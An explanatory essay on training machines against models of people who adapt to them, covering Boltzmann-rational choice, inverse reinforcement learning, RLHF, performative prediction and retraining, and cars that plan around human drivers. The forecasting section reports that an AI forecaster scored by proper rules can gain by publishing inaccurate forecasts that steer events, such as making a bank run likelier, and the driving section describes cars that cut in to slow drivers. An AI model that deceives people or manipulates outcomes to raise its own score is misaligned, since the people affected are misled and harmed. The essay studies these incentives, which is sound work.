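# Training a machine on a model of a person whose behaviour depends on the machine

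## A person who reacts to the machine that is learning from them

Machines that work with people often rely on a human model, an account of how a person acts. A self-driving car uses one to predict whether the driver in the next lane will give way. Chatbot training uses one to infer what kind of answer people want from the choices they make between answers. Engineers fit these models to records of behaviour, but how people behave depends on the machine they are dealing with. Drivers who repeatedly meet a self-driving car that drives aggressively may stop giving way to it, and someone whose assistant answers every question may give up sooner when working without it. Each change to the machine can therefore alter the behaviour the model describes, the data for the next round of training and the evidence about what the person wants. Researchers in robotics, reinforcement learning and AI safety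 have each studied parts of this loop, and they share a small set of definitions.

### Policies, rewards and decision processes

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that switches the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A reward is a number that scores each step. The thermostat gets 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a reward, a set of states (here, room temperatures), a set of actions (heater on, heater off) and a transition rule, which gives the chance of each next state from the present state and action alone. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy π with the highest J(π), its average total reward. Later rewards usually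 count for somewhat less in this total.

The thermostat's transition rule is the physics of the room, and the policy doesn't change how fast a given room loses heat. But a tenant's behaviour can depend on the policy. If the thermostat always keeps the flat warm, she may leave the windows open, and then the room cools faster than it did when the engineers measured it.

### Predicting people and interpreting them

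A human model can serve for prediction (what will this person do next?) and for interpretation (what does the thing they just did reveal about what they want?). The most common model for both purposes is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person picks option c as

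P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where r is the reward, the sum runs over all the options c′, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better one. Suppose that one route to work is worth a single point more than the only other route. With β = 0 the person takes the better route half the time, with β = 1 about 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99%. Mistakes are random in this model, and costly ones are rare.

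To interpret behaviour, an algorithm runs the same formula backwards. Bayes' rule turns the probability of a choice given a reward into the probability of a reward given a choice. Jeon and colleagues show how much behaviour fits this mould. Someone who hits a robot's off switch could have left it running, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In an example from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot watches a person in the morning and learns that she wants coffee. (The robot should then help her get coffee, and should not want any itself.)

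Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the idea to language models. People see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give preferred answers higher scores, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF dominated the training of chatbots in early 2023, and Lambert now counts it as one stage among several, alongside training on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF normally treats the people who compare answers as Boltzmann-rational, with a single fixed number, β, for the noise in their judgements, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

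Real people's mistakes are less random than the Boltzmann model assumes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each detour as an independent random error. The paper instead applies the exponential rule to whole policies, so four days of route A raise the predicted odds of a fifth.

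A model that predicts a person's behaviour well can still misinterpret it. In an essay on IRL with faulty models of people, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly but is entirely wrong about what the person wants. In another example, someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the model assumes that she knew the opening hours, it concludes that she wanted a walk. Both models are misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters makes them true of the real person, and in the first case this barely reduces predictive accuracy.

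Even when a designer only wants a simulated person for a robot to practise with, the most realistic model may not be the best one. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against a range of human models in simulations of highway driving and of handing over an object. The usual measures of how closely a model resembles human data did not consistently predict which model produced the better robot. In some cases, policies trained against the wrong distribution of human behaviour did better than policies trained against the true one.

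### The objective, and the problem that ordinary training solves instead

With these pieces it is possible to write down what a designer would like to maximise:

J(π) = V(π, H(π); θ).

Here π is the machine's policy. H is the response function, and H(π) is the policy that the person adopts when the machine follows π. θ stands for what the person wants, such as coffee rather than tea, or a room at 70°F. V is the expected total reward when the machine and the person each follow a given policy and θ sets the scoring. θ comes after a semicolon because nobody chooses it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use θ in the same way for their assistance games, in which the person and the machine share a reward that only the person knows. A machine outside such a game usually has to estimate θ too, using behaviour that comes from H(π).

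The policy π appears twice in the formula, so changing it affects the score both directly, through what the machine does, and indirectly, through how the person responds. Ordinary training includes only the direct effect. The designer records how people behave around the existing machine, with policy π₀, then looks for the π that maximises V(π, H(π₀); θ). This policy is best for a person who keeps behaving as people did around the old machine. Once the new machine is in use, the person's behaviour changes to H(π), and the score predicted in training no longer applies.

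*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave this mismatch a general form, in which the deployed policy changes both the rewards and the transition rule of the MDP. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) writes value as a function of two policies, the one that acts and the one to which the surroundings have adjusted. Conventional reinforcement learning is the special case in which the surroundings never adjust, so the two problems have the same answer. When the surroundings do adjust, the answers can differ, and the policy that repeated retraining settles on (a performatively stable one) need not be the policy with the highest J (a performatively optimal one).

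Standard RLHF gives the user even less chance to react to the machine. As Lambert describes it, the prompts come from a fixed dataset, each answer ends the episode, and nothing in an answer affects what the user writes next.

### Reacting, adapting and coming to want something else

Whether this matters depends on how the person's behaviour depends on the machine. The mildest form is a reaction to a single action, such as when the car noses into the lane and the driver behind brakes. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) models this as a best response, in which the person sees the robot's last action and picks whatever scores highest on their own reward. If the person's rule for reacting never changes, an ordinary MDP can represent it by treating the braking as a consequence of nosing in. The person then follows the same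 rule whatever the machine's policy, and H is constant. Training still goes wrong if the human model is open-loop, Jiang and colleagues' term for models that generate a person's actions without regard to the robot's.

Over repeated encounters, people also adapt to the machine's policy as a whole, so the rule that describes their reactions changes too. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and 10 at a simulator's steering wheel each meet an autonomous car 36 times. The car planned with a fixed model of how drivers respond and was rewarded for slowing them down. This worked at first, but by the end the online participants chose to pass the car more often (except at the roundabout, where few had ever yielded), and the simulator drivers made more progress along the road. The simulator drivers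 had all practised alone beforehand until they reached a near-expert score, so improving skill is unlikely to explain the change in their driving.

People can adapt to a machine without changing what they want. Someone steering a robot by remote control gradually learns how heavy it is and steers differently as a result. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) represents this learning as an internal estimate that changes with what the person observes.

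Help can also change how people work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants, in which some people had an AI assistant for a run of problems and then lost access to it. In the better controlled of the two experiments on fractions, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. They also skipped slightly more of those problems, but that difference could be due to chance. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of months of use.

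Evidence from medicine covers longer periods and is mixed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, by Budzyń and colleagues. After their clinics introduced AI detection, the endoscopists found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period with such a system, and found no significant change in what they detected after it was removed. Neither study randomised its doctors. The Norwegian study could also have missed a modest loss, because three of its seven less experienced endoscopists did 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase. I don't think either result settles the matter. A designer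 has to measure H for the people and the task at hand, because it is uncertain in advance whether there will be any effect.

The deepest form of dependence is a change in θ. In one model by Nikolaidis and colleagues, a person who watches the robot and sees the results may adopt the robot's reward as their own, with a probability that depends on what the robot does. J(π) then has no fixed standard, and somebody has to decide whether the person's old wants or new ones should be used to score the policy. Behaviour alone may not show that θ has changed. A driver who no longer gives way may have learned that the car always brakes, or may have come to care more about getting ahead.

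### Help and effort

A small example makes the loop concrete enough to calculate. It resembles a real problem in stroke rehabilitation, where robots support a patient's weak arm during exercises. In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) used a robot that adjusted its support by learning from tracking errors. Patients carried about half the weight of the arm, and the robot adapted to carry the rest. When a second task distracted them, they halved their effort and the robot took up more of the load. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) uses the term "slacking" for automatically reducing effort when errors are small. He knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. In one, the designers had not addressed slacking, and in the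 other, the robot moved the wrists of passive patients.

Let the machine supply an amount of help a, and the person an amount of effort h. The task needs a total of 4, and help has a price of its own, since a patient recovers by doing the work. The reward is

V = −(a + h − 4)² − a².

The first term penalises any gap between the total and 4, and the second penalises help. The machine's policy is just the number a, and the 4 plays the part of θ. The person eases off as help grows:

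h = 2 − a/2.

This is H(π) for the example, best read as the effort at which the person settles after some practice with help at level a. The formula is consistent with a finding by Secoli and colleagues, who report that people adapt to a robot's forces as if to minimise a mixture of error and effort. Someone who minimises (a + h − 4)² + h² chooses exactly h = 2 − a/2. The person is therefore limiting their own effort, whereas the reward favours giving less help.

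With no help, the person supplies 2, the total falls short by 2, and the reward is −4. A designer who records this effort and treats it as fixed would predict that one unit of help raises the total to 3 and the reward to −2. In fact, the person reduces their effort to 1.5, so the total is 2.5 and the reward is −3.25, which is better than with no help but well below the prediction.

The same half unit of slack can mislead an algorithm that is learning the target. A person working alone supplies half of the total they are aiming for. If the algorithm applies this rule to an effort of 1.5 and ignores the help, it will infer a target of 3.

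## Retraining against the person's latest behaviour

The simplest form of ordinary training freezes the policy of a person who learned the task alone and optimises the machine against it once. Because that policy includes no response to the machine, the designer in the help example expected too much from one unit of help.

An obvious remedy is to record the person again and retrain. Repeated retraining makes a routine of this: deploy a policy, wait until the person's behaviour settles, record it, find the best policy against the record, and start again. Each round solves

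πₜ₊₁ = the π that maximises V(π, H(πₜ); θ).

### Stable and optimal policies

Retraining comes to rest when the best policy against the latest behaviour is the one already in use. A policy πₛ with this property is performatively stable:

V(πₛ, H(πₛ); θ) ≥ V(π, H(πₛ); θ) for every π.

A performatively optimal policy πₒ satisfies a different inequality:

V(πₒ, H(πₒ); θ) ≥ V(π, H(π); θ) for every π.

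The stable policy only has to do better than other policies on the behaviour it produces, whereas the optimal policy has to do better than any other policy would once the person had adapted to that other policy.

Both ideas come from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which is about predictive models rather than robots. In its opening example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. A model is stable if its predictions fit the outcomes that follow from acting on them.

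In the help example, the best help against a fixed effort h is (4 − h)/2. Starting from no help, retraining goes like this:

| Round | Help | Predicted reward | Effort once settled | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | 2 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 1.5 | −3.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −3.13 | 1.375 | −3.45 |
| 3 | 1.3125 | −3.45 | 1.344 | −3.53 |
| Limit | 1.333 | −3.56 | 1.333 | −3.56 |

After the first round, every retraining makes the result worse, although each looks like an improvement based on the data available at the time. In round 2, for instance, the existing machine scores −3.25 and the designer predicts that retraining will raise this to −3.13, but the new machine scores −3.45. The process settles at a = 4/3, where the predicted and actual scores agree.

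Substituting the response h = 2 − a/2 into the reward before maximising gives −(a/2 − 2)² − a², which is highest at a = 0.8, where the effort is 1.6 and the reward is −3.2. Retraining would move away from this optimum, because a designer who saw an effort of 1.6 and took it as fixed would raise the help to 1.2, overlooking that each added unit of help reduces the patient's own effort by half a unit.

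### When retraining converges

The process settles faster when the person reacts less strongly to help. Let the effort be h = 2 − ka, where k is the effort lost for each unit of help (so far, k = 1/2). Each round then changes the help from aₜ to 1 + (k/2)aₜ, which multiplies its distance from the fixed point by k/2. With k = 1/2, each round removes three quarters of the remaining error. With k = 2, the help rises by 1 each round and there is no fixed point. With k = 3, the help grows without limit, starting 1, 2.5, 4.75.

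Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind. It involves three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that behaviour can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- γ measures how sharply the loss (the negative of the reward) curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting.
- β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. (It has nothing to do with the β of Boltzmann-rational choice.)

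Retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting point if ε < γ/β, because each round then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1. The condition can't be loosened in general, since for any β and γ there are cases with ε ≥ γ/β in which retraining never settles.

In the help example, the loss is (a + h − 4)² + a². Its slope in a is 4a + 2h − 8, which changes by 4 for each unit of a and by 2 for each unit of h. So γ = 4, β = 2, ε = k, and the condition becomes k < 2, exactly the threshold found above. (The 2020 theorem uses a β that also covers changes in the model. That would make it 4 here and guarantee convergence only for k < 1. The proof needs only the part that concerns the data, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, state the condition that way.)

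Retraining can converge on a bad policy. The stable policy in the example earns −8/(2 − k)², which is worse than the −4 earned with no machine once k exceeds about 0.59. This formula also assumes that the patient's effort can be negative, meaning that the patient pushes against the robot. If effort cannot be negative, then for any k of 1 or more, retraining ends with a help level of 2, a patient who does nothing and a reward of −8. The best policy in that case is to give no help, which earns −4.

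Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between stable and optimal models by 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The bound is useful when people barely react to the model. For the original patient with k = 1/2, over the range of help that retraining passes through, the bound is 4/3. This is the width of the whole range, so the bound excludes nothing. The true gap is 0.53. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) has an example in which ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Retraining is therefore guaranteed to converge, but it converges to the model with the highest loss.

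A designer can force retraining to converge by adding a penalty that isn't part of the real goal, a technique called regularisation. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) works this out for a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which people then watch for longer. Each new prediction is a constant reflecting the video's quality plus a multiple of the last prediction. The help example has the same form. If the designer adds a penalty of c·a² to the loss, each round multiplies the error by k/(2 + c), so retraining converges even for a patient with k = 3 if c is above 1. The penalty also moves the fixed point to 2/(2 + c − k). For the original patient, c = 1 puts it at 0.8, the true optimum, but the designer would have to know k already to choose that c.

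Hardt also shows that the designer can infer the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining. The help went from 0 to 1 to 1.25, so the second step was a quarter of the first. This means k/2 = 1/4, and the designer can jump straight to 4/3, or use k to calculate 0.8. This works only if the response is linear and constant. If the feedback varies over time, as it presumably would in a recovering patient, the ratio of successive steps no longer isolates its strength.

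### Thresholds and mixtures

Some responses don't vary smoothly with the prediction. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to schools that give extra support to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. In an extreme version, supported pupils would always graduate, the others never would, and the cutoff would be one half. A prediction of 0 then brings support, so everyone graduates, and the retrained model predicts 1. The school withdraws its support, nobody graduates, and the next model predicts 0. The predictions alternate for ever, and no single prediction is stable.

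Randomising avoids this problem. If the school's model predicts slightly above one half half the time and slightly below it the rest of the time, about half the pupils graduate, and no fixed prediction would have fitted the pooled data noticeably better. Farina and Perdomo prove that a stable mixture of models exists however people respond, and that common learning algorithms find one if the designer draws at random from the models they produce along the way. This matters because finding a single stable model can be computationally hard even when responses are continuous. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that just past the threshold εβ/γ = 1, the task is PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

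With people, the most important thing to limit is the number of deployments, because behaviour takes time to adjust after each one. Farina and Perdomo mention social media platforms that gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can launch a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of deployments their newer algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required, whereas the earlier method needed a power of it. A stable mixture is still not guaranteed to score well. In the help example, the policy that always gives 4/3 is a stable mixture.

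### Policies that act over many steps

A robot or a chatbot takes a sequence of actions, and its policy affects which situations come up as well as how people behave in them. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* extends the two definitions to this case and shows with a small example that a policy can meet one without meeting the other. Suppose an app shows a user items of two kinds, A and B. If it shows A with probability p, each A is worth ½ − εp and each B is worth ½ + εp, for some small ε. An app that shows only B is stable, because at p = 0 both kinds are worth ½ and switching gains nothing. But showing A a quarter of the time gives a higher average, ½ + ε/8, because the occasional A makes every B worth more. If the app shows only B, the data it trains on contain no record of this effect.

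To make retraining converge, the paper adds a penalty, with weight λ, on policies that concentrate on a few situations and actions. The theorem requires a very large λ. For example, suppose there are ten situations, each step counts for 90% of the one before, rewards are fixed, and transition probabilities shift by 0.01 for each unit of change in how often the machine visits each situation and takes each action. Then λ must exceed 1.9 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed 10, so the penalty far outweighs the reward the machine is meant to maximise.

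In simulation, much weaker penalties were enough. One simulated agent steered a token across a grid, and simulated followers could overrule its moves by majority, which reduced the reward. The followers adjusted to the agent's latest policy and chose by the Boltzmann rule. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle when the followers' β was 200, a value at which they almost always pick the better option. Such consistent followers are a problem because a slight change in the agent's policy can flip their choice, as with the school's cutoff. With β at 10, retraining settled if λ was large enough. Retraining is thus harder to settle when people always take the best option, as rational people are usually assumed to do.

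People also take time to adapt, and a designer may record them too early. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let behaviour depend on both the current policy and the previous behaviour. Suppose the patient moves only halfway towards the new level of effort before the next recording. After the first unit of help, the designer measures an effort of 1.75 instead of the eventual 1.5, and a reward of −2.56 instead of the eventual −3.25, so the machine looks much better than it is. Retraining on that record gives a help of 1.125, and repeated retraining approaches 4/3 more slowly.

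Rank and colleagues compare three schedules. The first retrains after every round. The second keeps each policy in place for several rounds and trains only on data from the last one, when behaviour has had time to settle. The third also waits, but trains on data from all the rounds, with more weight on recent ones. In a similar grid world, where the follower moved either 50% or 15% of the way to its new response each round, the third schedule settled fastest, with the policy held for three rounds at a time. Waiting can reduce the retraining and data needed, but all three schedules are designed to reach a stable policy, so none of them closes the gap between that policy and the optimal one.

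Chen and Huang gave the first algorithm that provably reaches a performatively optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps. It makes small random changes to the policy in opposite directions, deploys each variant, and measures the reward once the surroundings have responded, so it never trains on a frozen record. It uses the differences in reward to estimate the gradient of J(π), including the response term, then moves the policy part of the way in the direction that raises J(π). The theorem assumes that the surroundings respond smoothly, that every situation comes up reasonably often under every policy, and that regularisation outweighs the sensitivity of the surroundings. The regulariser rewards randomness in the policy, so the guarantee applies to the optimum of an objective that includes this bonus.

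Adding more regularisation doesn't always help, because the sensitivity term grows with it. For ten situations, four actions and the same discount, the condition can hold only if the transition probabilities shift by less than about one part in a million for each unit of change in the policy. The number of policies to evaluate grows with the fourth power of the accuracy, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many evaluations. The algorithm outperformed repeated retraining in Chen and Huang's simulation, and it may well work outside the conditions of the proof. But if each evaluation requires two weeks of practice from a patient, the method isn't feasible in its present form.

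### Whether people meet the conditions

Farina and Perdomo call the requirement that a model's influence be weak and smooth "patently false in practice", and cite doctors who treat anyone whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. Hardt similarly holds that, in real settings, a model's effect on its own data is too large to treat as an approximation error. All three are considering institutions that act on predictions. A single person who gets used to a machine may well change more gradually.

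*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) supports this, at least for a very simple task. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their action and on the hidden action of a machine, which was programmed to minimise a different quantity. There were three experiments, each with 20 participants. In the first, the machine kept adjusting its action to lower its quantity, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, play matched the Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its action alone, which corresponds to a stable policy. (The patient who minimises error and effort and the machine that maximises its reward also have a Nash equilibrium, at 4/3 each.) At the fastest speed, play shifted in the participants' favour, because the machine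 reacted almost at once and people could in effect take its reaction into account when choosing an action.

In the third experiment, the machine changed its rule for reacting instead. It tried two slightly different rules, compared its costs after the person had responded to each, and moved towards the rule with the lower cost. Play drifted towards the machine's optimum, which left the participants worse off, even though they kept responding sensibly to the bar in front of them.

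These results suggest that people can respond smoothly and close to optimally when the task has one dimension and the screen constantly shows the cost. The theorems depend on the size of ε, which these results don't establish for patients, drivers or people who write with a chatbot. The theorems' conditions guarantee convergence, but retraining can also converge in some cases where they aren't met. In practice, comparing predicted with actual reward, as in the table above, may be a better guide. If the gap between them persists over several rounds, the person is still reacting. A gap that closes shows only that the policy is stable.

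### Several fixed points

When influence is strong, retraining may also have several places to settle. Suppose that a machine writes drafts, and that an editor decides from past experience whether to check them. Polishing a draft costs 3, checking costs 4, and an unchecked rough draft costs 10 in errors. The total costs are then:

| | Editor checks | Editor doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Rough draft | 4 | 10 |
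| Polished draft | 7 | 3 |

If the editor in the records checks everything, the best policy is to leave drafts rough, because the total loss is then 4, compared with 7 for polished drafts. Rough drafts give the editor good reason to keep checking. If the editor in the records never checks, the best policy is to polish, and checking polished drafts is a waste of time. Both arrangements are therefore stable. The second has the lower loss, but a machine that starts with a careful editor will never reach it by retraining, because polishing adds 3 to the loss when the editor checks everything. If polishing added 5 instead, both arrangements would still be stable, but the first would have the lower loss.

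The condition of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees a single stable point. It does not hold here, because the editor's response jumps from always checking to never checking. Retraining still converges immediately, but the result depends on the starting point.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasting is the one setting where the stable solution has a clear advantage over the optimal one. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if the forecaster's expected score is highest only when the forecast matches their true belief. One such rule, the quadratic score, is 2pᵢ − Σpⱼ², where pᵢ is the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred and the sum runs over all outcomes. The theory behind these rules usually assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate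 Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when forecasts do affect events, a strictly proper rule can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect one. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

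f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after publication. The three fixed points here are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.82 on average. The highest average score, 0.892, comes from forecasting that a run is certain, which raises its true probability to 94.6%. This forecast is inaccurate, and publishing it makes a run far more likely than publishing a forecast of 10% would. It scores higher because it is easier to score well on a nearly certain event.

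Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only accurate forecast scores lower than an inaccurate one, even when forecasts influence outcomes weakly enough that there is only one fixed point. They also prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and score-maximising. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers.

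Better scoring rules help only in part. With two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts influence events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error as small as desired. But the penalties are very uneven, and the same small misstatement may lose exponentially more score near a probability of two thirds than near one half, so a model trained this way might learn to forecast well only in part of the range. With three outcomes, every proper rule leaves some error possible, and that error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

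Retraining avoids the problem because it ignores the forecast's influence on outcomes. If each new forecast only has to score well against the outcomes that followed the last one, then under a strictly proper scoring rule the stable forecasts are exactly the accurate ones. Ignoring influence left the stroke patient with less recovery, but here it removes the incentive to steer events, although the forecasts still affect them. In the bank example, retraining gradually moves a first forecast below 60% to 10%, and one above 60% to 90%, which is accurate but ruinous. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that one might use such a forecaster only for questions whose only fixed point is desirable.

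## Optimising through the person's reaction

If the designer already knows H, as a formula or as a simulator of the person, the machine does not need to treat the person's latest behaviour as fixed. It can optimise J(π) directly by changing its policy in whichever direction raises the score once the person has reacted.

### The direct term and the response term

By the chain rule, the gradient of the score has two parts:

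dJ/dπ = ∂V/∂π + (∂V/∂H)(dH/dπ).

The direct term, ∂V/∂π, is how much the score changes if the machine acts differently and the person behaves as before. The response term is how much the score changes with the person's behaviour, multiplied by how much that behaviour changes with the policy. Repeated retraining uses only the direct term, so it can settle on a policy where the response term is still large.

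In the help example, the direct term is 8 − 4a − 2h. The score changes with effort at the rate 8 − 2a − 2h, and each unit of help reduces effort by half a unit, so the response term is −½(8 − 2a − 2h).

| Help | Effort | Direct term | Response term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 | −4/3 | −4/3 |

Retraining stops at 4/3 because the direct term is 0 there. But the response term at that point is −4/3, so less help would be better. The two terms cancel at 0.8.

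A gradient reflects only the effect of small changes, so it can miss the benefit of a large one when the person's response has jumps. Suppose the machine polishes a fraction p of its drafts and the editor decides whether to check them. An editor who minimises the total loss keeps checking until p reaches 60%. Below that point, the response term is zero and the direct term favours less polishing, so a machine that starts with rough drafts and follows the gradient keeps producing them, as it would under retraining. Finding that it is better to polish everything requires comparing policies that are far apart.

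### A person who best-responds

If the person maximises a known reward, the machine can calculate dH/dπ without ever watching them react to a change. The stroke patient maximises R = −(a + h − 4)² − h², so they settle at the effort where the slope ∂R/∂h is zero. When the help changes, the effort has to change just enough to keep that slope at zero:

(∂²R/∂h²)(dh/da) + ∂²R/∂h∂a = 0.

In this example, the equation is −4(dh/da) − 2 = 0, so dh/da = −1/2. The technique is called implicit differentiation. It needs a smooth reward with a single best response, and it fails at corners, such as the point where the patient is already doing nothing.

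Game theorists call this arrangement a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a plan, anticipating that the follower will pick the best reply to it. The optimisation is nested because evaluating each of the leader's possible plans requires first solving the follower's problem.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made an autonomous car the leader and a human driver the follower. The car chooses a short sequence of movements instead of a whole policy, and the driver responds with their own sequence over the same period. Sadigh (2017) explains in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that the car learns the driver's reward beforehand, by IRL from demonstrations in a simulator. It then uses implicit differentiation to improve its plan, carries out the first step and plans again.

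The method assumes that the driver can foresee what the car will do over the next few moments. Sadigh prefers this to solving the full game between car and driver, partly because that game is too hard to compute and partly because people don't work out equilibria in everyday tasks. She accepts that the assumption would fail against an adversary.

The planner produced recognisable driving habits that nobody had programmed as signals. It cut in ahead of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then interacted with the car in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only things like speed and avoiding collisions, while the other conditions added a term for the intended effect, such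 as a penalty on the square of the person's speed. People drove more slowly, moved to the intended side and crossed first more often when the car planned for each of these effects (p < 0.001 in every case). Their behaviour didn't match the car's model exactly, but the model was accurate enough for the car to influence them as intended.

The experiment tested whether the car could influence drivers, and the control car wasn't optimising for that, so the results provide little evidence about whether the influence improved traffic. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports in its abstract an efficiency gain for a car that plans this way, compared with one that treats people as moving obstacles. A car can also influence drivers without a special reward term for doing so, since cutting in can be the quickest way to its destination.

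A planner that looks further ahead has more opportunities of this kind. In one scenario in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), the autonomous car started behind a human driver in the next lane. A short-horizon planner overtook the driver but never merged, whereas planners with an added long-term layer overtook and merged in front.

### Making the person part of the state

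People carry what they learn from one encounter into the next, but a best-response model has no memory of past encounters. A designer can represent this learning by adding the person's current habits or beliefs to the state of the MDP. The transition rule then describes how both the person and the physical world change, so any standard planning method will take the person's reaction into account without calculating the response term separately.

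The more weight the machine gives to future sessions, the more of the patient's reaction it takes into account. Suppose the patient moves halfway towards the new level of effort between sessions. A machine that optimises only for the current session settles at a help of 4/3, as retraining does. If each session counts for half as much as the one before, the best long-run help is about 1.18. If each counts for 90% as much, it is 0.91, and it approaches 0.8 as that percentage approaches 100.

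A machine that plans ahead may even fail on purpose. In Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a person and a robot arm clear a table together. The arm can't lift the far bottle while it is full of water, and when it reaches for a bottle it may knock a bin of cups off the table. The person knows neither fact at the start. The reward is the number of objects that end up in the bins:

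| | Person clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot takes the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot takes both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, the person clears only cups. Each time the robot tries something, the person has a 90% chance of learning the best reply to that action. Over three rounds, trying for both bottles every time earns 7.56 on average, even though it always earns zero in the first round. Going for the near bottle every time earns 6.78, and doing nothing earns 6. With only two rounds, the figures are 3.6, 3.8 and 4, because there is too little time to make up for the reward lost while the person learns.

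Sixty people played three rounds each. Some worked with a robot that used this model, and others with a robot that assumed a single demonstration would teach them everything. The second robot started with the near bottle, because that loses less, and then tried for both. But people could not learn from a falling bin that the other bottle was too heavy. In the version where the robot could not ask people what they had learned, six out of ten failed to empty the bottle in the second round. The first robot's average total was 42% higher in that version and 52% higher in the version where it could ask. The task was very short, and in simulations the advantage shrank as the number of rounds grew, since people eventually learned the payoffs under either robot.

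*Game-Theoretic Modeling* also shows why designers simplify the person's state. If the robot has to infer what the person has learned, the number of states triples with every extra robot action. If the robot can observe the person's knowledge directly, planning becomes easy. Once the person has learned the reply to one action, the best policy is to repeat that action until the end.

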